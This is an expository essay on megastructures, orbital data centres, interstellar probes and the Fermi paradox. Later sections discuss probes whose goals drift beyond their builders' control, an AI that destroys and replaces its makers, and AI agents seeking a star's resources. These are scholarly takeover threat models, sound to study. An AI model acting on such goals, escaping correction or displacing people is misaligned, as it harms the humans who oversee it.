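| A tenth as much power for lifting | 59 |
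| Starting panels cover one hectare | 40 |

How long the project takes depends most on the manufacturing delay. The project can waste quite a lot of energy and still finish within a lifetime, but only if manufacturing is fast.

The loop doesn't account for how fast Mercury can lose heat. By the end of the simplified version, the collectors would be sending about 10²⁴ watts to the planet. If most of that became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 22,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that iron and rock boil at around 3,000 kelvin and that even the most heat-resistant solid melts at about 4,000. The launch machinery would get too hot after roughly two decades, and growth would stall. Even if half the energy went into lifting material, the remaining work would add decades to millennia, depending on what temperature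 the machines could withstand. At 2,000 kelvin, the estimate is about 850 years.

A builder could avoid much of the heat problem by using less material. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over a frame. Film for the whole sphere would weigh about a third as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. The blog post suggests moving the mining to the asteroid belt, where many small, cold bodies can shed heat more easily than one planet. The heat limit is therefore a strong objection to the 31-year timetable but a much weaker one to building a swarm at all.

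Mercury is also a difficult place to start. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, prefers Mars. A spacecraft has to change its speed by 12.6 kilometres a second to enter orbit around Mercury, compared with 2.8 for Mars, and Mercury's crust is only about 1 per cent iron because most of its iron is in the core. Smith's swarm of 5.5 billion satellites would take up to fifty years to match humanity's power use in 2019, about 18 terawatts. The Mercury plan expects more than a trillion times as much power in less time, largely because its growth compounds.

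### Six hours of sunlight

The six hours in the title of "Eternity in six hours" is the time needed to launch the fusion probes, which need the most energy of the main cases. A 15-tonne probe travelling at 80 per cent of light speed has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Sending two to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.5 billion probes and 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm delivers a third of that to the launcher, which passes half of what it receives to the probes, so the launches take 21,600 seconds, or six hours. The same calculation gives half an hour for the fission probes and a little over two hours for the antimatter probes.

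With 500-tonne replicators, the times rise to between 750 and 11,400 years, still very short on a cosmic scale. However, the heavier fission probes would need about 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium, tens of thousands of times as much as the paper estimates Mercury contains. The more cautious assumption about replicator mass therefore rules out fuelling the fission probes from Mercury alone.

Armstrong and Sandberg also estimate how many galaxies could have sent probes that reached us by now. A probe that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have travelled about a billion light years, and roughly 2.6 million galaxies are within that distance. For probes that left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed, the number rises to 388 million, because the volume of space within range grows with the cube of the distance. Such early starts are plausible, since by one estimate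 three-quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

These are counts of possible starting points, and any of the galaxies might contain no civilisations. They still make it harder to explain our silent sky by luck or local disasters, because the explanation would have to hold in millions of places.

Someone would also have to want to launch the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg, like Hanson, think a minority would be enough once energy was cheap, perhaps space enthusiasts, a religious movement or people fleeing a government. The government might then send "police probes" ahead to stop them. A civilisation might also launch to reach its targets before a rival.

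The plan supports expansion and, to some extent, displacement, since police probes could prevent anyone else from building. It gives little support to conversion, because it converts only one star system to power the first launches, and probes arriving in a new galaxy might need only one more, or small collectors on planets in a dozen systems. Police probes could wait unnoticed without altering the stars. The plan may help with persistence, because only two or three generations of copying separate the first replicator from the last, which leaves less opportunity for the replicators' aims to drift.

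### What engineers can do so far

Some parts of the plan already exist on a small scale, including solar panels in space, fission reactors and data storage in DNA. Existing spacecraft are far slower than the plan requires. The fastest, the Parker Solar Probe, has reached about 0.06 per cent of the speed of light. Relativistic launchers and antimatter rockets break no known law of physics, but nobody has built anything close to them.

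No one has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, either. A 2016 study by researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 480*, describes a possible first step. It starts on the Moon with 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment that cannot yet copy itself. Robots would make simple machines, like those of the 1700s, and improve them over six generations until they could make all their own electronics. The researchers thought this might take a few decades. Even 12 tonnes of equipment weighs 400,000 times as much as the 30-gram replicator.

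Researchers disagree about how much self-replication matters. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls it a near-term capability for humanity that may arrive before interstellar propulsion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats full replication as a "strong and dangerous requirement" and proposes probes that carry spare parts, scavenge, repair themselves and copy only some of their components. That might work for travel between nearby stars, but a 30-gram probe alone in another galaxy could not rely on deliveries of spare parts.

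Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan is robust because most steps have alternatives. This is fair for the launcher and the collectors, but the replicator relies on several optimistic assumptions at once. A 30-gram device has to lie dormant for up to billions of years, repair damage from dust, survive braking, find a suitable asteroid and then build an industry. Living things have some of these abilities separately, but an acorn rarely survives more than a couple of years in storage.

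### How fast could advanced AI build it?

Some writers on AI expect machines to make such projects much faster. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has suggested that a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably take only a year or two to develop nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at close to light speed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this prediction and separates it into the claims that AI systems will improve very quickly once they can do all AI research, and that enough of them could then build almost anything within a few years.

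In their essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho find the first claim quite plausible, but they object that hardly anyone has examined the second by asking how hard particular technologies are to build. They propose choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating what the AI workers can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time or resources needed. They regard the Armstrong–Sandberg plan as a striking example of exploratory engineering, but it makes no explicit assumptions about the number or speed of AI workers.

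Denain and Ho cite two successes against the objection that such forecasts never work. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. They concede that they hand-picked these cases and that a list of failures might look much worse. To the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, they reply that this isn't necessary, because if a billion AI systems at the level of human experts could build something in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too.

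Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* describes a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, using panels that need to last only a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. When factories and supply delays are included, it could double in roughly ten days to a month. As in the Mercury plan, delays matter more as the energy needed for construction falls.

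Binder's system is on Earth, and he warns that robots and computer chips may multiply more slowly than solar panels. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US industrial data to estimate that full automation could double a whole economy's output about once a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* says physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, with nanotechnology as the last stage.

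Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings. At one doubling a year this would take 55 years, and at one a month under five years, before allowing for travel time or the heat limit. Better engineers could shorten the five-year manufacturing delay or avoid using Mercury altogether, but they could not increase the rate at which a planet at 2,000 kelvin radiates heat.

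It is also unclear whether anyone would choose to grow this fast. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on an online forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

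## Computing in orbit today: SpaceX's million-satellite application

On 30 January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. SpaceX called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The plan is tiny compared with a Dyson swarm, but the company has its own rockets and a commercial reason to build.

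### What SpaceX asked for and what it got

According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX wanted orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. Some would be tilted 30 degrees to the equator, and others would be sun-synchronous, passing near the poles and keeping the same angle to the Sun all year. If a sun-synchronous orbit follows the line between day and night, the satellite hardly ever enters the Earth's shadow. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that SpaceX expected its higher sun-synchronous satellites to be in sunlight more than 99 per cent of the time and planned to use the 30-degree orbits for peaks in demand. Lasers would carry data between the satellites and to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, which would relay it to the ground.

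US rules normally give an operator six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX asked for an exemption, arguing that it needed radio frequencies only as a backup and would not keep anyone else from using them. Amazon, which is building a competitor to Starlink, urged the FCC to refuse. According to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026), Amazon called the project a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and said it would take centuries. At SpaceX's 2025 pace of about 2,500 satellites a year, launching a million would take about 400 years.

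The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026. It gave SpaceX, which now calls the project Starmind, more time to deploy the satellites but did not exempt it from deadlines. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that the approved orbits reach only 1,002 kilometres and that each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across.

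### Why put computers in orbit?

SpaceX said it applied because of the "explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026). US data centres drew an average of 20 gigawatts in 2023. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, cites projections of 37 to 66 gigawatts by 2028, and notes that the main difficulty is often getting electricity to the site rather than generating enough of it. In many parts of the United States, a grid connection can take up to five years, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). In the right orbit, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, with little need for batteries.

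Forethought doesn't think the limits on the ground constrain companies yet, because they can build their own gas and solar plants. Computing in orbit therefore has to compete on cost. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing over five years would cost $37 billion on the ground, using solar panels with gas backup. In orbit, it would cost $48 billion with launches at $250 a kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. The cheaper cases also assume lighter hardware. Launches currently cost about $1,500 a kilogram. Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of every total, so even the cheapest orbital version would save less than a fifth of the cost on the ground.

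Those launch prices depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which was still making test flights in November 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Forethought calculates that reaching $100 a kilogram would require flying each Starship about ten times. It expects orbital data centres to remain a minor part of the industry until 2030, but thinks they could plausibly provide much of the new capacity built in the following decade.

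Other companies have started smaller projects. Starcloud's 60-kilogram test satellite carried one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip, into orbit in November 2025. The chip draws at most 700 watts, according to *AsterMind V1* (2026). Google's Project Suncatcher would put the company's own AI chips on satellites flying in tight clusters.

### Radiators and launch mass

Like Bradbury's shells, a data centre in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it. Slava Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considers a satellite whose computers use one megawatt. Other equipment raises the total to 1.25 megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. A radiator at 350 kelvin emits about 650 watts per square metre and absorbs about 150 from its surroundings, so the satellite needs 2,500 square metres of radiator. It also needs 5,640 square metres of solar panels. The satellite would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes,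 or 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing.

Hotter radiators could be much smaller, since the heat they emit rises with the fourth power of temperature. Making them 10 per cent hotter would cut the area by about a third. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiators, and modern chips slow down at around 85°C.

Forethought is more optimistic about cooling than Turyshev. It estimates that thin carbon-fibre radiators could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station, and that cooling would make up only 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost. Forethought's radiators would therefore weigh 3 to 6 kilograms per kilowatt, while Turyshev allows 12.5. Part of the difference is that Forethought assumes panels radiate from both sides, while Turyshev counts only one. Nobody has flown such light radiators at the necessary scale.

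SpaceX's figures are more optimistic than Turyshev's or Forethought's. Converge Digest reports that the application describes a million tonnes of satellites adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne. That allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the whole satellite. Turyshev's panels and radiators alone weigh 22.8 kilograms per kilowatt under ideal conditions, and Forethought's lightest versions weigh about 11. Across Turyshev's full range of masses, a million tonnes would supply 17 to 29 gigawatts instead of 100.

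*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a design that might narrow the gap. It sandwiches the chips between the solar cells and the radiator in a single panel, which would remove much of the supporting structure. Launching a million tonnes a year would still require 5,000 to 6,700 Starship launches, however much computing that mass provided. Existing approvals allowed 145 launches when Forethought published its analysis in May.

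Turyshev also calculates that if the satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching them would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 a kilogram in total to compete with power, cooling and buildings on the ground. A launch on SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9 rocket costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that, not including the satellites. This is a serious objection to building the constellation now, but a weaker one if Starship becomes as cheap as SpaceX hopes.

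### Radiation, repairs and slow links

Radiation gradually damages electronics and can flip bits in memory. Google tested one of its AI chips with a proton beam and saw the first memory irregularities at 2,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but no permanent faults up to 15,000. Forethought estimates that a chip behind a centimetre of aluminium would absorb about 750 rads over five years at an altitude of 550 kilometres, less than half the dose at which the irregularities began.

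The radiation dose rises quickly with altitude. Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometres to start degrading within a year or two, even with shielding. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (2026) models SpaceX's proposed constellation at 686 to 1,002 kilometres, which could put many of the satellites in this range. Thicker shielding would add weight, although Forethought points out that shielding costs little compared with the chips.

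Ordinary breakdowns may be a bigger problem. About 9 per cent of the processors in one large Meta cluster failed each year, and technicians replaced them. At that rate, an orbital data centre that nobody could repair would lose 38 per cent of its capacity in five years, leaving some of its panels and radiators unused.

Slow connections limit the kind of work the satellites can do. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data at every step, and current laser links between distant satellites carry only 1 to 100 gigabits a second. Google hopes to reach 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits by keeping its satellites within about a kilometre of one another. Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier because each satellite can handle requests separately. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) also says that the rate of undetected errors in a proton test is acceptable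 for inference, but that it is not yet clear whether training could tolerate it.

The link to the ground is slow too. Turyshev estimates that clouds and gaps in coverage would reduce a 200-gigabit-per-second laser link to an average of about 26 gigabits per second. A one-megawatt satellite could exchange only about 15 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour of computing. He therefore thinks the best early uses are processing data collected in space and adding computers to communications satellites. Long calculations with little input or output might follow if costs fell far enough.

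### Collisions

A million satellites would be roughly 50 times as many as there are now. SpaceX's existing satellites make more than 300,000 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions, or 35 to 40 each. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one manoeuvre a second, and the number would probably be higher because each satellite would have more neighbours to avoid.

Forethought takes some reassurance from Starlink, which has had no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. But that record is still statistically compatible with an annual risk of about one in 9,000 per satellite. At that rate, a million satellites would suffer about 110 losses a year, and Starmind's satellites would be large targets. A collision could also set off a cascade like the one Lacki found in Dyson swarms, known in Earth orbit as Kessler syndrome. Avoiding it would require the same constant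 steering as in a swarm.

### How much heat a planet can take

Over a much longer period, waste heat is a reason to move heavy industry off a planet. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If people released extra heat equal to 1 per cent of this, the planet would warm until it radiated 1 per cent more. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the temperature would rise by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or roughly 0.7 kelvin for an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin. Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in the air, would probably increase the warming.

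This limit applies even to clean energy. A fusion plant emits no carbon dioxide, but all the energy it supplies still ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, since the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they capture anyway. A civilisation that wanted far more power than its planet could safely shed as heat would have to use most of it off the planet or accept a hotter world.

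However, today's data centres are far below this limit. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 60 times humanity's total power use. If SpaceX built its 100 gigawatts a year on the ground instead, and powered it all with fusion, reaching that level would take about 12,000 years. Planetary heating therefore cannot explain why a company might move computers into orbit this century, though grid connections and launch prices can.

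### Almost sixteen factors of ten

The table compares SpaceX's figure with the power a Kardashev II civilisation would have. The last column shows how many factors of ten separate each entry from the Sun's output.

| Power | Watts | Factors of ten below the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip | 700 | 23.7 |
| Turyshev's example satellite | 10⁶ | 20.6 |
| One year of SpaceX's proposed additions | 10¹¹ | 15.6 |
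| Human power use in 2018 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 13.3 |
| Waste heat that would warm the Earth by about 0.7 K | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 11.5 |
| All the sunlight a shell 1,000 km above the Earth could catch | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 9.2 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 0 |

An extra 100 gigawatts would raise humanity's position on the decimal Kardashev scale by about 0.0002. Adding that much every year would take 3.8 × 10¹⁵ years to match the Sun's power output, more than 250,000 times the present age of the universe. Compounding growth would get there in about 52 doublings, if it could be sustained that long.

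SpaceX also couldn't reach the goal by filling the orbits it has applied for. Even a complete shell 1,000 kilometres above the Earth would catch less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and it would leave the Earth in darkness. Forethought says that computing in space could eventually grow nine orders of magnitude beyond the limit on Earth, but this would require collectors around the Sun, probably built from material mined in space. SpaceX's plan is a "first step" only in the sense that cheaper rockets and experience with large constellations might help someone attempt to build those collectors later.

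### Customers on Earth

The application is good evidence that demand for computing can push industry into space. Cheaper electricity and faster construction could be reason enough, even if nobody at SpaceX values a converted solar system for its own sake. Smith mentions a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, which makes the motive look less like one founder's enthusiasm. But all nine are responding to much the same market, so their plans are weak evidence of what other species, or our own distant descendants, would want.

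The same motive could also keep the computers near Earth, because most of the customers are there and want answers quickly. A satellite in low orbit adds a few milliseconds of delay. One on the far side of the Sun would add more than a quarter of an hour each way, and a computer at the nearest star would add more than four years. Commercial demand from Earth might therefore lead people to turn some of the solar system into computers without giving them a reason to expand beyond it.

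The constellation might not last, either. Each satellite would last five years, so SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million working. If chips became much more efficient, power on the ground became cheaper or customers lost interest, the company could stop replacing them and the constellation would dwindle within years. Astronomers also objected that the satellites would damage their view of the sky. The FCC ruled that this was outside its jurisdiction, but a later government could give a regulator authority over it or restrict the launches.

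## Machines, uploads or people: who would make the journey

A data centre in orbit can rely on the Earth for customers, new software and replacement satellites, but travellers to another star would have to manage with what they carried and what they found there, perhaps for centuries. They could be people, an AI or uploads. The choice affects both the cost of getting there and what they would build on arrival. People would need somewhere to live and grow food, whereas uploads would need computers.

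### What each traveller weighs

The energy needed for a launch is proportional to the traveller's mass. At speed v, a mass m has kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At half the speed of light, γ is 1.155 and the kinetic energy is 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram. The table shows how long humanity takes to use that much energy.

| Payload | Mass | Energy at half light speed | Equivalent human energy use |
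|---|---|---|---|
| Small replicator | 30 grams | 4 × 10¹⁴ joules | 22 seconds |
| One person's share of a crewed ship | 100 tonnes | 1.4 × 10²¹ joules | 2.3 years |
| AI probe with its own supercomputer | 260 tonnes | 3.6 × 10²¹ joules | 6 years |
| Large replicator | 500 tonnes | 7 × 10²¹ joules | 12 years |
| Crewed ship for 100 people | 10,000 tonnes | 1.4 × 10²³ joules | 230 years |

Fuel for braking would raise all these figures, by the same factor if every traveller used the same kind of rocket.

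The estimate of 100 tonnes per person comes from Hein and Baxter's *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018). Much of the difficulty is life support. According to Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), a person in an industrial country typically depends on 3 to 10 hectares of land, while the International Space Station has about the internal volume of a Boeing 747. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship with couples, life support and a factory would technically be a self-replicating probe, since the passengers could have children and the factory could build more ships. They reject this design because it would weigh thousands of tonnes and its passengers might not get along.

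Hein and Baxter's design for the 2050s is a probe carrying a human-level AI. It weighs 260 tonnes, with 40 tonnes of computers, 100 of solar panels, 100 of radiators and 20 of everything else. They assume that the AI needs 10²⁰ operations a second, a thousand times the highest estimate for a human brain that Bostrom reports. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the same kind of hardware would weigh about 260 kilograms. But they are optimistic about the radiators, which shed roughly three to six times as much heat per kilogram as Forethought expects from thin carbon fibre. Hein and Baxter think the payload might shrink to about a kilogram by 2090 if computers kept improving, which would give the builders a reason to keep postponing the launch.

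Stored uploads weigh almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain. At the storage density of DNA, eight billion people would fit in about seven kilograms. An AI's software could be just as light, and most of Hein and Baxter's 260 tonnes is for running the AI before the probe has built anything. A probe that could make its own computer from an asteroid would not need to carry one. Hanson expects interstellar "seeds" of roughly this kind in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. They might contain a single mind or the information for making trillions, but not a human crew.

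### The journey and the arrival

People cannot tolerate much acceleration for long. The Armstrong–Sandberg coilgun would subject its probes to 100,000 times Earth's gravity. To bring a crew to half the speed of light at one Earth gravity, a launcher would have to push for about seven months across a seventh of a light year.

At half the speed of light, a ship would reach the nearest star in eight and a half years, or a little over seven by the crew's clocks. At a tenth of light speed it would take 42 years, and most stars are much farther away. A machine could be switched off for the journey. Hein and Baxter's AI would have to be off between stars, because it would have no starlight to power it.

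Machines also tolerate more radiation than people. A dose of about 400 rads in a short time kills roughly half of those who go untreated, whereas Google's AI chip first showed memory irregularities at 2,000 rads. Hein and Baxter warn that cosmic rays could still destroy a dormant AI's circuits, so it would need shielding, hardened electronics or a way to repair itself. Centauri Dreams' *Immortal Interstellar Probes* adds that the electronics and power systems would have to keep working for decades, centuries or longer.

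Uploads could travel as a signal instead of aboard a ship. At 10 terabytes a day, the rate in the Dyson Minds workshop's example, a radio link would take ten days to transmit one person. But something else would have to get there first to build the receiver. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that a civilisation made of software could put its settlers in the probes and colonise the Galaxy as fast as it explored. If he is right, the slowness of human settlement is a poor guide to how fast other civilisations would spread.

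A probe might also deliver people without carrying any adults. It could carry frozen embryos or print DNA sequences received by radio, and machines would then raise the first children. Hein and Baxter doubt that building android parents would be enough. Children probably pick up many of their microbes from other people, and nobody fully understands what else they need from a human society.

### Designs for AI probes

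Hein and Baxter classify probes by what the AI must do without help. An Explorer carries out a science mission planned at home, and a Philosopher devises its own research and may build copies of itself. A Founder builds habitats or reshapes planets, and an Ambassador deals with any aliens. They thought existing methods could run an Explorer, although it would do badly if conditions were unlike its training data. For a Philosopher they suggested a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its goals, once it has proved that the change will earn it a higher reward. They left open how to ensure that such a probe stayed harmless.

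More recent engineering work is mostly about missions within the solar system. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) calls for onboard AI to choose which data are worth sending home and to act without waiting for mission control. In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) tested an AI control system on a robotic lander at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where it had to collect samples as conditions changed. But according to *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most autonomous spacecraft so far have used fixed algorithms and criteria chosen in advance.

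Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes a 10-kilogram interstellar probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed. Its kinetic energy would equal about nine hours of the sunlight falling on a square kilometre near the Earth, but it would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. Hein and Baxter expected human-level AI and the first interstellar launch at around the same time, in the middle of this century. AI has since advanced much faster than spacecraft, so a suitable AI may exist long before a ship that can carry it.

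### Tipler against Sagan

When Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with machines in 1980, he removed the cost of keeping travellers alive. He also made the project cheap, because the home civilisation would pay for only one probe. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he lowers his estimate of the time needed with present-day rockets to 100 million years and argues that almost any motive would justify one launch, including curiosity or a wish to contact others. A species that wanted to outlive its star would eventually have to leave. Since no probes are here, he concludes that nobody else in our part of the universe has ever been able to send one.

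Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that sensible civilisations would not build self-replicating probes, because any species clever enough to build one would see the danger. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that if the copying continued unchecked, a single probe's descendants could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into more probes within two million years.

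Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) finds no clear winner between Sagan and Tipler. Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, the assumption that our situation is not special, and Tipler on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. But Tipler has the stronger argument about prudence, because Sagan and Newman's argument requires nearly everyone to be prudent.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, works out how few exceptions it would take. In a universe that was not expanding, the fraction of galaxies that probes had reached after time T would be

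f = 1 − exp[−λT − (π/3)nλu³T⁴],

where λ is the rate at which each galaxy launches a first probe, n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and u is the speed of the probes. The first term in the exponent covers launches within a galaxy, and the second covers probes arriving from elsewhere. Speed has such a large effect because a probe ten times as fast can reach a thousand times the volume.

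Kipping's full calculation includes cosmic expansion and allows launches from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At a tenth of light speed, probes would have reached half of all galaxies by now if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. Close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. By the same equation, ten times as many launches would leave only a thousandth of galaxies unreached. For the slower probes to leave much space empty, prudence could fail in no more than about one galaxy in 100,000.

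However, Kipping assumes that the probes never stop and that no observers like us can arise in the regions they fill. These assumptions describe the runaway machines that Sagan and Newman feared, but they poorly describe a small explorer that makes a few copies of itself and then sits on an asteroid. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, notes that NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no probe on Vesta or Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, but a 30-gram machine would have been far too small for its cameras to detect. Tipler's starting point, that nobody is here, is strong evidence only against probes that rebuild what they find or make themselves obvious.

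Tipler also replies to the fear of losing control of intelligent probes. He regards them as our "mind children" and says our biological descendants will change unpredictably too. This is true, but a cautious civilisation could accept slow change in its own descendants and still refuse to release probes it could never recall.

### Copying errors and changing goals

Sagan and Newman worried about faulty copies that multiply without limit. According to Wiley, Tipler's answer was to design the probes so that any mutated copy would fail to start. A simple checksum might be enough. This is a short number calculated from the whole blueprint, and it almost always changes if the blueprint does. With a 256-bit checksum, a random error would go undetected about once in 10⁷⁷ cases, and putting one probe at every star in the galaxy takes only about 10¹¹ copies.

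Wiley adds a comparison with the human body, which goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. The comparison is less convincing because a probe factory might be less reliable than a cell, and one failure could affect the whole Galaxy.

Checksums can protect a probe's blueprint from copying errors, but they don't protect its hardware. Kowald points out that even with perfect software, slightly inaccurate tools make slightly worse tools. In his toy model, a probe's condition after n generations is qⁿ. He sets q at 0.95, so each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, and assumes that copying fails once function falls below 10 per cent. With stars five light years apart, the probes die out after 45 generations, 225 light years from home. The result is very sensitive to q. By the same formula, probes losing 1 per cent per generation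 would travel about 1,150 light years, and those losing 0.01 per cent would travel about 115,000, enough to cross the Galaxy.

Kowald accepts that probes that copy themselves accurately enough would not deteriorate, just as living cells keep their errors under control. He argues that nobody would bother to build them, because individuals who live a few thousand years at most would want quick results from nearby stars. This argument, too, must hold for every builder everywhere, and it looks especially weak if the builders are uploads or AIs with no fixed lifespan.

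Mutants might also start eating other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, model this with the equations biologists use for predators and prey. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants, then

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

Here α is the originals' growth rate, β the rate at which they are eaten, δ the mutants' gain from eating them, γ the mutants' death rate and B the mutation rate. The crucial term, Ay, represents mutants growing on raw material, as the originals do, so they don't starve when their prey runs out. If A is larger than γ, the originals die out, but the expansion continues because the mutants multiply about as fast as the originals would have done. Wiley thinks predators could never catch the probes at the leading edge, which are already moving outwards at full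 speed, so the expansion would continue in that case too.

Chen and colleagues advise against a "kill" code that switches a probe off when it has mutated too far. A further mutation might produce predators that could live only on the original probes, and the total population would then level off or rise and fall instead of growing exponentially. They count this as a failure because they want the probes to spread, but a civilisation with Sagan's worries might prefer that outcome.

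A probe's goals are harder to protect than its stored instructions. A checksum can detect accidental changes to the instructions, but an intelligent probe also changes by learning, and a Philosopher is useful only if it learns. The builders could not easily correct a probe 100 light years away, because its report and their reply would together take 200 years. Wiley expects a brilliant probe to notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal, and suggests dismissing any failure that we can't imagine happening to a group of wise human explorers. By that test, a sudden urge to convert the Galaxy into probes seems unlikely, but gradual drift seems quite likely, because human settlers have often developed aims that their home countries did not share. Drift makes it less likely that all the descendants would keep to one purpose, such as building computers, but it gives them no common reason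 to stop.

### If an AI replaced its makers

Some explanations of the silent sky involve AI destroying the civilisations that create it. Ivliev cites a proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett that AI may develop so quickly that it acts as a Great Filter before a civilisation is secure on several planets. But the AI might outlast its makers. It could then take over their factories and rockets and send out the same probes, with no need for farmland. Extinction by AI therefore doesn't explain the silence by itself.

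An AI that destroyed its makers could explain the silence from other civilisations if it then broke down because it could not yet maintain power stations and chip factories, or if it survived but stayed at home. Sergey Popov suggested in 2026 that civilisations will delegate their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would not expand across the Galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that it would have better reasons to expand, such as keeping backups of life and knowledge in other star systems, although he expects it to do this quietly. Popov may well be right about some AIs, but his explanation for the silence has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's, because a few exceptions could fill a great deal of space.

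The absence of visible alien civilisations is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI is to its makers. It is some evidence, though, against the idea that AIs often take over and then visibly rebuild whole galaxies.

### Whether anyone is on board

A machine could spread through the Galaxy whether or not it was conscious. Centauri Dreams suggests that we may never be able to measure machine consciousness fully, and that we could explore alongside machines without knowing whether they were conscious. If value depends on experience, though, their consciousness would greatly affect what the expansion was worth. Unconscious machines could fill a galaxy with calculations that benefited nobody. If the machines were conscious, there could be so many of them that their happiness or suffering would far outweigh everything people have felt on Earth.

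In Moravec's thought experiment, a robot surgeon uploads a patient's mind, and the patient reports feeling no different. But a program that copied the brain's behaviour exactly would produce the same report even if it felt nothing. A civilisation that uploaded everyone might therefore be unable to tell whether anyone had survived.

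## Why anyone would want a star's output: resource-seeking AI and astronomical waste

Machines that could rebuild a star system would still need a reason to do it. Dyson declined to discuss motives, and Bradbury found them hard to predict, but several writers on AI predict that agents with almost any aim would find a star useful, whether or not anyone is conscious inside the machines. Bostrom has also made the moral argument that every star whose output goes unused wastes energy that could have supported good lives.

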